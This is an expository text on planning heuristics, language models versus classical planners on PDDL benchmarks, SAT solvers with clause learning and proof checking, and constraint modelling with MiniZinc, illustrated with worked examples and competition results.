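FF doesn't have the exact value, but in practice it did very well in 11 of the 12. This explains much of its success in the competitions, where many domains had the structure that suits relaxed plans. The analysis is little help with a new domain, because Hoffmann had to prove these properties by hand, with full details in a 138-page report. He admits that his first attempt to detect them with a program was not very successful. Hoffmann and Nebel had also proved that deciding whether a problem contains any dead ends is PSPACE-complete, so a general test would be as hard as planning.

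### A heuristic that is almost perfect

Even an excellent heuristic may not keep the search small if the plan must be optimal. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good Is Almost Perfect?*, proved that in several common domains A* has to expand exponentially many states even if the heuristic's error never exceeds a small constant. In some of these domains, other methods can find an optimal plan in polynomial time.

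The truck with twenty parcels shows why. The shortest plan has 42 steps, and A* must expand every reachable state whose *f* is below 42, because one of them might lead to a shorter plan. Suppose the heuristic is always too low by exactly 1. Every state on any shortest plan has an *f* of 41. The truck can load the parcels in any order, so every possible selection of loaded parcels lies on some shortest plan. There are 2^20 such selections, about a million, and as many possible selections of parcels already unloaded at B. A* therefore expands about two million states. Greedy search with the same heuristic would go almost straight to the goal.

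The difficulty comes from the number of equally good plans. Dinh et al. (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, similarly proved that when a heuristic is accurate to within a small factor, there are limits on the work of A* that depend only on the distribution of solution costs. Helmert and Röger concluded that in many applications the search itself would have to change. In this example, a planner that treated the parcels as interchangeable would only have to track how many were on board, leaving a few dozen states.

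### Language models given the same files

Corrêa and colleagues compared planners with language models on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The language models received the PDDL files and two worked examples from other domains, and had one attempt per problem and no tools. A separate program checked their plans.

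In a second test, the researchers replaced every name in the files, such as "drive" and "truck", with a random string, so the names no longer meant anything. The table shows how many problems two planners and the best language model each solved.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
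| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | 204 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's overall lead comes from two domains. In Childsnack and Spanner it solved 89 problems to Scorpion Maidu's 53, but in the other six it solved 156 to Scorpion Maidu's 181. Spanner is a bad case for the delete relaxation. A worker walks down a corridor, collecting spanners to tighten nuts at the far end, and cannot turn back. Each spanner works only once, but in the relaxation it never wears out, so once the worker has one, the estimate gives the planner no reason to collect more. A language model that works out from the problem description that more are needed can have the worker pick up every spanner on the way.

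The lead of 11 problems is also too small to rely on. Scrambling the names raised Gemini's score in Transport from 30 to 34, probably by chance rather than because meaningless names help. Still, the overall result is impressive, since GPT-3.5 had solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 only 20.

Other models depended much more on the names. GPT-5's score fell from 205 problems to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their structure alone, which may have helped it draw on similar problems from its training. In the four it never identified, its score fell by only seven problems.

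Corrêa and colleagues list the same scores for the planners in both tests, reasoning that scrambling names does not affect symbolic planners. The heuristics' definitions don't depend on names, but LAMA builds on Fast Downward, which sorts actions alphabetically, so new names could still change how LAMA breaks ties.

Tests of other recent models give mixed results. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), success rates for models planning directly in three domains, including a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, ranged from 6.2% to 64.2% for GPT-5.2 and from 56.1% to 97.9% for Claude 4.6. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in each of two domains, Blocksworld and Grippers, while Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within 300 seconds. The researchers deliberately chose problems that would strain the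 planners, so these results don't measure typical performance. Fast Downward's score in Grippers is surprising if the domain resembles the older Gripper domain, which Hoffmann placed among the easiest for relaxed plans, but less so if the planner was looking for optimal plans.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, asked language models with up to 27 billion parameters separate questions about parts of planning. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the answers about which actions apply and what they change, but made little difference to the answers about landmarks and reachable facts, both of which planners compute to guide their search.

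Language models also need far more computing resources. The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test used one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors. A checking program can reject a model's invalid plans, but it cannot supply plans the model misses or show that a plan is optimal. A* with an admissible heuristic guarantees an optimal plan if it finishes with one, and a complete planner that exhausts all reachable states without finding a plan has proved that none exists.

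## SAT solvers: search that learns from its conflicts

A planner can also translate its task into propositional logic and leave the search to a SAT (satisfiability) solver, whose code contains nothing about states, actions or goals. The solver looks for an assignment of true or false to the variables that satisfies the formula, which it usually reads as a list of clauses. Each clause joins literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. For example, the clauses (p ∨ q), (¬p ∨ q) and (¬q) have no satisfying assignment, because (¬q) requires q to be false, and then (p ∨ q) requires p to be true while (¬p ∨ q) requires p to be false.

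In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman proposed treating planning as a satisfiability problem. *SAT Competition 2020* (Froleyks, Heule and colleagues, 2021) lists planning, hardware verification and the generation of test patterns for circuits among the first breakthrough applications of SAT solvers.

### The truck problem as a formula

The formula needs a variable for every fact at every moment and for every action at every step. Four steps have five moments, so the truck problem needs 25 variables for its five facts and 24 for its six actions, 49 in total. The variable inTruck₂, for example, means that the parcel is in the truck after step 2. Each step needs 47 clauses:

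| What the clauses require | Example | Clauses per step |
|---|---|---|
| An action's preconditions hold before it | ¬unloadB₃ ∨ truckB₂ | 10 |
| An action's effects hold after it | ¬unloadB₃ ∨ parcelB₃ | 12 |
| A fact changes only if some action changes it | ¬inTruck₁ ∨ inTruck₀ ∨ loadA₁ ∨ loadB₁ | 10 |
| Two actions never share a step | ¬driveAB₁ ∨ ¬loadA₁ | 15 |

The clauses about change express the same constraint as Reiter's successor-state axioms, that a parcel can get into the truck only if someone loads it. Five more clauses state the starting facts and two state the goal, bringing the total to 195. Exactly one of the variables' about 563 trillion combinations of values satisfies the formula, and it represents the plan "load, drive, unload, drive back". With three steps, the formula has 38 variables and 148 clauses and is unsatisfiable.

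A person gives the solver a different goal by changing the two goal clauses. The solver has no estimate of the distance to the goal and handles these two clauses like the other 193. The goal still affects the search from the first guess, because the solver can reason backwards in time as easily as forwards. Suppose it guesses that the truck drives off empty in step 1. The parcel then cannot be on board before step 3, so the truck must load it at A in step 3 and unload it at B in step 4, which leaves no step for the drive from A to B. The solver reaches this contradiction without making a second guess.

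Each formula covers only one plan length, so a SAT-based planner tries one length after another. Froleyks and colleagues note that the hardest formula is usually the last unsatisfiable one, just before a plan becomes possible. If no plan exists, the planner needs another stopping condition. The truck problem's five facts allow at most 32 states, so the planner could stop after trying length 31, but with 62 facts the limit is far too high to reach.

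The number of steps also depends on the encoding. With twenty parcels and a large truck, the shortest plan has 42 actions, and an encoding with one action per step needs 6,110 variables. Later "parallel" encodings let actions share a step if they do not interfere. The truck can then load all twenty parcels in step 1 and unload them in step 3. The whole plan takes four steps, and the encoding needs 638 variables. However, the plan with the fewest steps may not have the fewest actions.

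### One conflict, step by step

Nearly all modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. The solver alternates between decisions, in which it guesses a variable's value, and propagation. In propagation, it looks for clauses whose literals are all false except one unassigned literal, and makes that literal true. If every literal in a clause becomes false, the solver has a conflict, and it derives a new clause that rules out the cause.

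Take four clauses: (¬a ∨ b), (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d), (¬d ∨ e) and (¬b ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e). The formula also has a variable x, which does not occur in any of them. The solver decides a, then x, then c:

| Decision level | Assignment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is true | decision |
| 1 | b is true | (¬a ∨ b) |
| 2 | x is true | decision |
| 3 | c is true | decision |
| 3 | d is true | (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) |
| 3 | e is true | (¬d ∨ e) |
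| 3 | conflict | (¬b ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e) |

To analyse the conflict, the solver works backwards from the false clause, (¬b ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e). The last literal to get a value was e, which was forced by (¬d ∨ e). Resolving these two clauses cancels e and gives (¬b ∨ ¬d). This new clause follows from the original clauses, so it is true in every solution. Its only variable from the latest level is d, so the solver stops resolving and adds the clause to the formula.

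The solver then returns to level 1, the earliest level at which the new clause forces a variable's value. This undoes the assignments to c and x, although x had nothing to do with the conflict. Because b is still true, the new clause makes d false, and (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) then makes c false. All four clauses now hold.

DPLL, an older procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962, uses the same propagation but does not learn clauses. After the conflict, it would keep x, change c to false and continue. If it later had to try the other value of x, it could set c to true again and fail in the same way. With thirty irrelevant decisions between a and c, it might repeat that failure about a billion times. The learned clause prevents this repetition.

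The solver could have continued the analysis back to the decisions and learned (¬a ∨ ¬c). Most solvers stop at the first clause with only one variable from the latest decision level, a rule called the first unique implication point. In the example, this clause also applies when something other than a makes b true.

### Propagation, choice and forgetting

Solvers spend most of their time on propagation. To speed it up, the solver watches only two literals per clause and checks the clause only when one of them becomes false. Checking every clause that contains a newly false literal would be slow, because most of these clauses still have several literals without a value and can't force an assignment yet. Suppose the solver watches ¬b and ¬c in (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d). When b becomes true, ¬b is false, and the solver watches d instead. When c becomes true, it finds no replacement for ¬c, so it makes d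 true. In a clause of a hundred literals, dozens of unwatched literals can become false without any work on that clause, and the solver does not have to move the watches back when it undoes assignments.

Solvers choose the next decision using an activity score for each variable. A variable's score rises when it takes part in a conflict, and all scores decay over time, so the solver prefers variables from recent conflicts. In the example, the scores of b, d and e would rise, but the score of x would not. Earlier solvers tried to satisfy as many clauses as possible with each decision, which took a long calculation. Activity scores take little computation and require no analysis of what the variables mean. Unlike a planner's heuristic, they do not estimate how far the search is from a solution.

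Solvers also store each variable's last value and reuse it, so x would be true again after the jump unless propagation made it false. Reusing values is especially useful because solvers often restart, abandoning all their decisions but keeping the clauses they have learned.

Learned clauses soon slow down propagation, so solvers periodically delete many of them. One common measure of a clause's value is its "glue", the number of different decision levels among its literals when the solver learned it. The clause (¬b ∨ ¬d) has a glue of 2 because its literals belong to levels 1 and 3. Solvers tend to keep clauses with low glue and delete the others.

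A solver can also simplify the formula itself. To eliminate the variable d from the four original clauses, it resolves each clause that contains d with each clause that contains ¬d, then replaces those clauses with the results, (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ e) and (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬e). Eliminating e gives (¬b ∨ ¬c), and eliminating b gives (¬a ∨ ¬c). If these variables occur nowhere else, one clause has replaced four without any search, and the solver can work out the values of the eliminated variables at the end. Eliminating a variable can also make a formula much longer, so solvers do it only when the number of clauses stays within a limit. Early solvers simplified once, before the search. Later ones also simplify during the search, and their developers have to decide how often and for how long.

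### From GRASP to Kissat

João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced conflict-driven clause learning in GRASP in 1996. Chaff added watched literals and activity scores in 2001. MiniSat, from 2003, was clean and efficient, and many later developers modified it. Its descendants include Glucose, which introduced glue, and, through Glucose, the Maple solvers that won SAT competitions from 2016 to 2019. Armin Biere wrote a separate series of solvers, including CaDiCaL and its successor Kissat.

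Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, collected winners of past competitions, repaired old code where necessary, and ran everything on the same hardware with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. An extended version of the study, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, gives the number of problems solved from each year's competition:

| Solver | 2002 set (100) | 2022 set (400) | 2023 set (400) |
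|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm, 1992 | 2 | 14 | 51 |
| GRASP, 1997 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Chaff, 2001 | 32 | 47 | 87 |
| MiniSat, 2006 | 61 | 147 | 125 |
| Glucose, 2012 | 71 | 201 | 156 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 76 | 266 | 256 |
| Kissat-MAB, 2021 | 80 | 284 | 223 |
| SBVA-CaDiCaL, 2023 | 79 | 272 | 285 |

Since the hardware was the same throughout, these gains come from better programs. Learning alone was not enough, as GRASP, which learns, solved fewer problems in the two recent sets than Boehm, a DPLL solver without learning. The large improvement came with Chaff, which greatly reduced the computation needed for each step.

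The ranking of the best solvers depends on the problem set. The 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 18 fewer problems than Kissat-MAB in the 2022 set but 33 more in the 2023 set. Competitors must submit new problems, and Biere and colleagues suggest that in 2023 some teams submitted ones that suited their own techniques. The selection rules can also disadvantage old solvers. In 2020, the organisers discarded new problems that MiniSat could solve in under ten minutes. Such rules cannot explain the whole trend, since newer solvers also did better on the 2002 problems.

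Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, compared modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers with old solvers on new ones. They concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as better hardware. Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus" because some of the old solvers gave wrong answers. For example, zChaff reported an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable within a tenth of a second. But Biere and colleagues found that correcting the errors made the contribution of better algorithms look even larger.

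### What these solvers can and cannot prove

The solver derives every learned clause by resolution steps like the one that produced (¬b ∨ ¬d). When it finds a formula unsatisfiable, its learned clauses therefore amount to a resolution proof ending in the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. So if every resolution proof for a formula is long, the solver must take a long time, however well it chooses its decisions.

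Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved in 2009 that, conversely, if a formula has a short resolution proof, a clause-learning solver with restarts can find one that is at most polynomially longer, provided it always makes the right decisions. The method is therefore nearly as powerful as general resolution, but their proof doesn't provide a way to find those decisions.

*Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, 2014) drops the assumption of perfect decisions and analyses a solver that decides at random and restarts often. If a formula with *n* variables has a resolution proof in which no clause has more than *k* literals, then with probability at least one half the solver detects that the formula is unsatisfiable after a number of conflicts that grows no faster than *k*² ln(*kn*) *n*^(2*k*+1). This bound is large but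 polynomial in *n* for fixed *k*, growing roughly as the fifth power of *n* for *k* = 2 and the seventh for *k* = 3. The solver does not have to look for short clauses. It may never learn the clauses in the proof, but propagation eventually produces the same results as if it had.

The proof assumes that the solver never deletes a learned clause, but real solvers delete them often. It also doesn't cover formulas whose short proofs need long clauses. For those there is probably no general way to choose well, because Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that, unless P = NP, no program can always find a resolution proof in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

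### Eleven parcels and ten trucks

Some very simple problems have only long resolution proofs. Suppose eleven parcels each need their own truck and there are ten trucks. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. Written as a formula, the problem has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a parcel with a truck. Eleven clauses give every parcel at least one truck, and 550 more prevent two parcels from sharing one. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proofs of such formulas, called pigeonhole formulas, grow exponentially with the number of trucks.

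A clause cannot directly express "there are more parcels than trucks", so a solver has to rule out individual arrangements. Many of these differ only in how the trucks are numbered, and ten trucks can be numbered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the problem.

The delivery problem with twenty parcels and one large truck can run into the same kind of difficulty. Its plan needs 42 actions, so the formula for 41 steps can be satisfied only if 42 actions fit into 41 places. Haken's theorem does not cover this formula, which has extra variables and constraints, but a solver still has to prove that the actions do not fit, without being able to count them. The parallel encoding removes the difficulty because the number of steps no longer depends on the number of parcels.

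Another remedy is symmetry breaking. A symmetry of a formula is a way of exchanging its literals that leaves the set of clauses unchanged, such as swapping truck 1 with truck 2 throughout. A program can find symmetries by turning the formula into a graph and running software that detects graph symmetries. It then adds clauses that rule out some of the equivalent solutions but keep at least one. These clauses can be long and numerous. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) notes that they can slow the search badly, especially when the formula has a solution.

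Anders and colleagues use a method that adds only clauses with one literal, each of which fixes the value of a variable. In the parcel problem, we can number the trucks so that parcel 1 is in truck 10. Parcel 2 is either in the same truck or in another, which we can call truck 9. Parcel 3 is in one of these two or in a third, which we can call truck 8, and so on. The program can therefore put parcel 1 in truck 10, exclude parcel 2 from trucks 1 to 8, exclude parcel 3 from trucks 1 to 7, and continue this pattern for later parcels. This fixes 46 of the 110 variables.

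The solver now needs no decisions. Parcel 1 occupies truck 10, so propagation puts parcel 2 in truck 9, parcel 3 in truck 8, and so on until parcel 10 is in truck 1 and no truck is left for parcel 11. A single pass of propagation thus refutes a formula that would require exponentially many steps by resolution alone.

This works only if the formula contains the right symmetry. A small change, such as excluding one parcel from one truck, can remove part of it. The method also requires clauses like "parcel 1 is in some truck" whose literals appear nowhere else in the formula, so that a solution never needs to place a parcel twice. Anders and colleagues built the method into Satsuma, a symmetry-breaking program, and found that it took less than 1% of the average solving time. Longer symmetry-breaking clauses still pruned the search better in unsatisfiable formulas.

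A solver can also avoid Haken's bound by defining new variables. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that pigeonhole formulas have short proofs if each step may introduce a new variable that abbreviates a combination of existing ones. SBVA-CaDiCaL, which won in 2023, adds such variables when they shorten the formula. It does not search specifically for Cook's proofs, and finding useful definitions for an arbitrary formula remains difficult.

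### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Kissat and programs derived from it have recently dominated the competition's main track, which is for solvers that run on a single processor core. In 2024, Kissat came first on satisfiable formulas, on unsatisfiable ones and overall, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals* (2024). *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modified version, AE-Kissat-MAB, won in 2025 with 327 of 400 problems solved, and that Kissat was second with 321.

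Symmetry breaking took longer to reach first place. In 2024, a version of Kissat with another symmetry-breaking program, BreakID, came second on satisfiable formulas (Heule, Iser and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2024*, 2024). A combination of Satsuma and Kissat finished outside the top three in 2025. In 2026, a newer combination of the two won the main track by solving 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), a report by the group behind the parallel solver Mallob. The competition uses different problems each year, so the drop from 327 to 276 does not mean that solvers got worse.

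Mallob, which also used Satsuma in 2026, won the parallel track by solving 300 problems on 32 cores, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. On 800 cores with a limit of 200 seconds, it solved 301. With 32 cores it could use about six times as much processor time per problem as the main-track winner, and with 800 cores about 32 times as much. If all three tracks used the same problems, as the main and parallel tracks did in 2020, Mallob solved only about 25 more than that winner with this extra time. The comparison is rough because the machines differed, but it fits the theory, since extra processors help little when solving time grows exponentially.

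### Proofs that another program can check

When a solver finds a solution, a program can easily check it by substituting the values into the formula and confirming that every clause contains a true literal. An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a proof, because a bug in the solver's tens of thousands of lines of code could have made it miss a solution.

The usual proof is a list of the clauses the solver learned, in order, ending with the empty clause. A checker can verify each clause by propagation alone, without searching. To check (¬b ∨ ¬d) in the earlier example, it assumes that b and d are both true. Propagation then makes e true through (¬d ∨ e), which makes (¬b ∨ ¬d ∨ ¬e) false, so the learned clause must hold.

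Symmetry breaking requires a different kind of step, because nothing in the original clauses implies that parcel 1 must be in truck 10. The proof must instead show that adding the clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. For each such clause, Satsuma records an exchange, for example of two trucks, that converts any solution the clause excludes into one it allows. Until recently, checking such proofs for longer symmetry-breaking clauses was slow. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) describes a way to speed up one part of the work, reducing the time needed to define an order over *n* variables from a multiple of *n*² to a multiple of *n*.

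SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires main-track solvers to supply proofs and accepts several checkers, some of whose code has been formally proved correct. In 2020 the organisers gave solvers 5,000 seconds for each problem and checkers 45,000 seconds for each proof, although by 2025 checking usually took about as long as solving. Of the 64 entries in 2020, the organisers disqualified six for giving assignments that did not satisfy the formula, and moved four others out of the main track because their proofs were invalid.

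Mathematicians have used such proofs to answer questions that nobody could settle by hand. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in 2016. It asks whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. The encoding has one variable per number and two clauses per triple. For 3, 4 and 5, these are (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅), so the three numbers cannot be all blue or all red. Heule, Kullmann and Marek found a colouring for the numbers up to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

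The proof took about two days on 800 processor cores and filled almost 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it. The problem can be stated in a few lines of mathematics, but the solver's general method was not enough by itself. The mathematicians first divided the problem into about a million smaller ones, using a heuristic they had developed for this purpose, and the clause-learning solver then worked on each. Anyone who trusts the encoding and the checker can accept the result without trusting the heuristic.

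### What developers tune

The rules for propagation and conflict analysis are the same for every formula, and a learned clause is correct whichever variables the solver chose. Developers mainly tune the parts that affect speed: how quickly activity scores decay, when to restart, which learned clauses to keep, and how much time to spend on simplification. Biere and colleagues say that developers test new techniques on problems from earlier competitions. One Maple solver from 2016 changes its method of choosing variables after 2,500 seconds, whatever the formula. That is half the time limit used in recent competitions.

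Many solvers now alternate between one mode that restarts rarely, which helps find solutions, and another that restarts often, which helps prove there are none. Kissat's entries in the 2020 SAT Competition included separate versions tuned for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. Since 2026 the competition has given separate awards to solvers that AI systems have tuned or written, according to its *Competition Tracks*.

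Tuning on a mixture of problems can still help with a particular domain. The 2020 competition had a planning track with formulas from ordinary and hierarchical planning. None of the entrants had optimised a solver for planning, and the three highest-ranked solvers were also strong in the main track. The best solver solved 80 of the 200 formulas.

Other uses give less encouraging results. Stepan Kochemazov, Alexey Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested winners from 2016 to 2020 inside a program for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. Such a program calls its SAT solver many times on slightly different formulas. According to Biere and colleagues, the newer solvers beat MiniSat in this test on only two families of problems.

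## Constraint solvers and the effect of how a problem is written

A SAT solver needs hundreds of clauses to express that eleven parcels must each have their own truck, and it cannot count the parcels. A constraint solver can express the same condition as a single constraint. Its input, a constraint satisfaction problem, consists of variables, a finite domain for each variable (here, the set of values it may take, not a family of problems), and constraints. Each constraint allows some combinations of values for some of the variables, and a solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. In a constraint optimisation problem, the solver must also minimise or maximise a quantity such as total driving time.

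Like a SAT solver, a constraint solver alternates between guessing a variable's value and propagation, which here means removing values that cannot be part of a solution. If a variable has no values left, the solver goes back to an earlier guess and tries another value.

### Three parcels and three hours

Suppose parcels x, y and z must leave at different hours. Parcels x and y can leave at hour 1 or 2, and z at hour 1, 2 or 3. A person could write this as three inequalities: x ≠ y, x ≠ z and y ≠ z. The solver enforces arc consistency by checking each constraint and removing any value of one variable that has no compatible value in the other variable's domain. Here it removes nothing. If z leaves at hour 1, x can leave at hour 2, and so can y. The solver checks each pair separately, so it doesn't detect that x and y would both need hour 2.

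A global constraint, here all-different(x, y, z), covers a whole pattern of this kind. It lets the solver keep a value only if all the other variables can take compatible values at the same time. If z took hour 1 or 2, only one hour would be left for both x and y, so z must leave at hour 3. The same reasoning shows, without any guessing, that eleven parcels cannot each have their own truck when there are only ten trucks.

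Jean-Charles Régin published an efficient algorithm for the all-different constraint in 1994. It matches each variable to a different value, then removes from each variable the values that no complete matching can give it. This takes more work than checking pairs of variables with separate inequalities. For *n* variables with *n* values, *Dual Modelling of Permutation and Injection Problems* (Hnich, Smith and Walsh, 2011) gives a worst-case time proportional to *n*⁴ for all-different and *n*² for the inequalities.

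### One model, several kinds of solver

MiniZinc is a language for writing constraint problems independently of any one solver. A model for the parcels could look like this:

```
include "globals.mzn";
int: n;
array[1..n] of set of int: allowed;
array[1..n] of var 1..n: hour;
constraint forall(i in 1..n)(hour[i] in allowed[i]);
constraint all_different(hour);
solve satisfy;
```

A separate data file supplies the numbers:

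```
n = 3;
allowed = [{1,2}, {1,2}, {1,2,3}];
```

To schedule other parcels, a person changes only the data. A compiler combines the two files and flattens them into FlatZinc, a simpler language without loops. *Text2Model* (2026) notes that the compiler expands all-different into pairwise inequalities by default. A solver's developers can supply their own definition instead, such as one that passes the constraint to Régin's algorithm.

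For a SAT-based solver, the translation introduces a Boolean variable for each statement such as "z leaves at hour 1" and writes the constraints as clauses. An integer-programming solver can use the same variables as numbers, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Let x₁ be 1 if x leaves at hour 1, and so on. Each parcel leaves once, so x₁ + x₂ = 1 and y₁ + y₂ = 1. At most one parcel leaves at each hour, so

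x₁ + y₁ + z₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ + y₂ + z₂ ≤ 1

Adding these gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0, so z must leave at hour 3. Integer-programming solvers usually begin by allowing fractions, and the argument still holds when they do. But if the translation uses a separate inequality for each pair of parcels, such as x₁ + z₁ ≤ 1, the solver can set all six variables for hours 1 and 2 to one half. It then has to search to establish that z leaves at hour 3, which follows immediately from the other translation.

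CPMpy, a Python library from KU Leuven, similarly rewrites one model for constraint, SAT, integer-programming and other solvers. *PB26 competition solver submission* (Bleukx and Bierlee, 2026) describes the process.

### Propagation that produces clauses

A constraint solver can also learn from its conflicts. In lazy clause generation, which Olga Ohrimenko, Peter Stuckey and Michael Codish introduced in 2007, the solver represents statements such as "z > 2" as Boolean variables. Each time propagation removes a value, the solver records the reason as a clause.

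Suppose the three parcels can each leave at any hour from 1 to 5, and the solver's guesses have limited x and y to the first two hours. The all-different constraint then forces z > 2, and the solver records the reason as the clause (x > 2 ∨ y > 2 ∨ z > 2). If a conflict follows, the solver uses such clauses to analyse it as a SAT solver would. The method is called "lazy" because the solver writes only the clauses its search needs, while a full translation into SAT would write them all in advance.

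CP-SAT, part of Google's OR-Tools library, is a solver of this type, according to Bleukx and Bierlee. It also uses techniques from integer programming and can run different search strategies in parallel on several processor cores.

### Missionaries and cannibals, rewritten five times

Amarel (1968), in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, showed how much a problem's difficulty can depend on how it is written. He reformulated the missionaries and cannibals puzzle five times to make it easier to solve.

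In the first formal version, every person has a name, and loading the boat, crossing and unloading are separate actions. Amarel proved that if the missionaries are safe on both banks before and after a crossing, they are also safe in the boat, so the rule about safety in the boat is redundant and a whole crossing can be one action. Each of the six named people and the boat can still be on either bank, which gives 128 combinations. The next version records only how many missionaries and cannibals are on the left bank and where the boat is, which leaves 32 states.

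Amarel then used a symmetry in time. Reversing a solution and swapping the banks gives another solution, so a program needs to search only the first half. After five crossings, it reaches a state with one missionary and one cannibal on the left bank and the boat on the right. Swapping the banks gives a state with two of each on the left, with the boat. The sixth crossing, the one that seems to go backwards, connects these two states.

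The last version replaces single crossings with longer moves, each a fixed routine. The search space has at most seven states, and the solution takes three moves, which stand for six, one and four crossings. The same moves work for larger groups. They also show why five missionaries and five cannibals cannot cross in a boat for two.

Amarel found these moves by studying a diagram of the states. He believed programs of the time could make some of the changes themselves, such as replacing names with numbers. He left open whether the diagram that helped people would also help a machine, but he argued that finding a good representation should be part of what the solver does.

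### Langford's problem

Hnich and colleagues measured the effect of such choices in a constraint solver. One of their test problems was Langford's problem, which is to arrange pairs of numbers in a sequence so that one number lies between the two 1s, two lie between the two 2s, and so on. The sequence 23421314 is a solution for the numbers 1 to 4. In the version they called L(3,12), each number from 1 to 12 appears three times, and the same rule applies to consecutive copies.

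One model has a variable for each copy of a number, with the copy's position as its value. Another has a variable for each position, with the copy at that position as its value. Every solution of one model translates into exactly one solution of the other. A combined model has both sets of variables and "channelling" constraints, which require that copy *i* be at position *j* exactly when position *j* holds copy *i*. These constraints already ensure that no two copies share a position.

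The table gives the time a 1,200 MHz Pentium III computer took to prove that L(3,12) and L(3,15) have no solution. In the first column of times, the solver assigns the copies in a fixed order. In the others, each time it picks the variable with the fewest values left. In the models with channelling, it can pick this variable from either set.

| Model | L(3,12), fixed order | L(3,12), fewest values | L(3,15), fewest values |
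|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise inequalities | 131.0 s | 10.3 s | 1,601 s |
| All-different | 35.4 s | 3.6 s | 415 s |
| Channelling | 41.9 s | 2.2 s | 172 s |
| All-different and channelling | 50.5 s | 2.8 s | 232 s |

With the fixed order, all-different was the fastest because it reduced the number of dead ends from 949,878 to 279,468. All-different takes much longer in the worst case, but the solver spent about the same time per dead end, roughly 0.13 milliseconds. With the flexible order, channelling alone was faster. A number may have many possible positions while some position has only one possible number left, and a solver with both sets of variables can act on this. For L(3,15), these changes made the solver about nine times faster than with pairwise inequalities.

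A redundant constraint follows from the others, so it cannot remove a solution, but it can expose a dead end earlier. Adding channelling to the pairwise model reduced the time for L(3,12) from 131 seconds to 73 with the fixed order. Adding pairwise inequalities on both sets of variables to the channelling model raised the time from 42 seconds to 114, while the number of dead ends stayed at 312,926. Channelling had already ruled out everything the inequalities could, but the solver still had to check them.

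The order of assignment does not affect the set of solutions either, because the solver eventually tries every value it has not ruled out. It does determine how soon a bad choice leads to a contradiction. Assigning the variable with the fewest remaining values first made the pairwise model almost thirteen times faster on L(3,12).

### Constraints that remove solutions

Symmetry-breaking constraints change the set of solutions. Reversing a Langford sequence gives another valid sequence, so the six solutions of L(3,9) form three pairs. Hnich and colleagues removed one of each pair by keeping the middle 9 out of the second half, with an extra rule for the case where it is exactly in the centre. This is safe if the user wants just one solution or wants to know whether one exists. A user who needs all six can recover the others by reversing the three that remain.

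The organisers of the MiniZinc Challenge, an annual competition, once overlooked this difference. MiniZinc (2018) reports that their answer-checking program enforced the redundant and symmetry-breaking constraints in the models, and so rejected correct solutions. After the correction, two local-search solvers, which improve a complete assignment by small changes, each passed 24 tests they had previously failed.

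Removing symmetric solutions can also make the remaining ones harder to find. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026), which uses linear inequalities over 0–1 variables, tested the solver Exact with and without symmetry breaking. Without it, Exact solved 359 of 492 problems, finding solutions to 138 and proving that 221 had none. With symmetry breaking, it solved 357, finding solutions to five fewer problems and proving that three more had none. These differences are in the expected direction but small enough to be due to chance.

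In the same competition, CP-SAT running on one core solved 324 problems when it read the files directly and 383 when CPMpy translated them first. Separate teams submitted the two entries and may have used different versions or settings, so the translation may not explain the whole gap. On 16 cores, the gap shrank to 398 versus 401, plausibly because a solver running many strategies at once depends less on how the problem is written.

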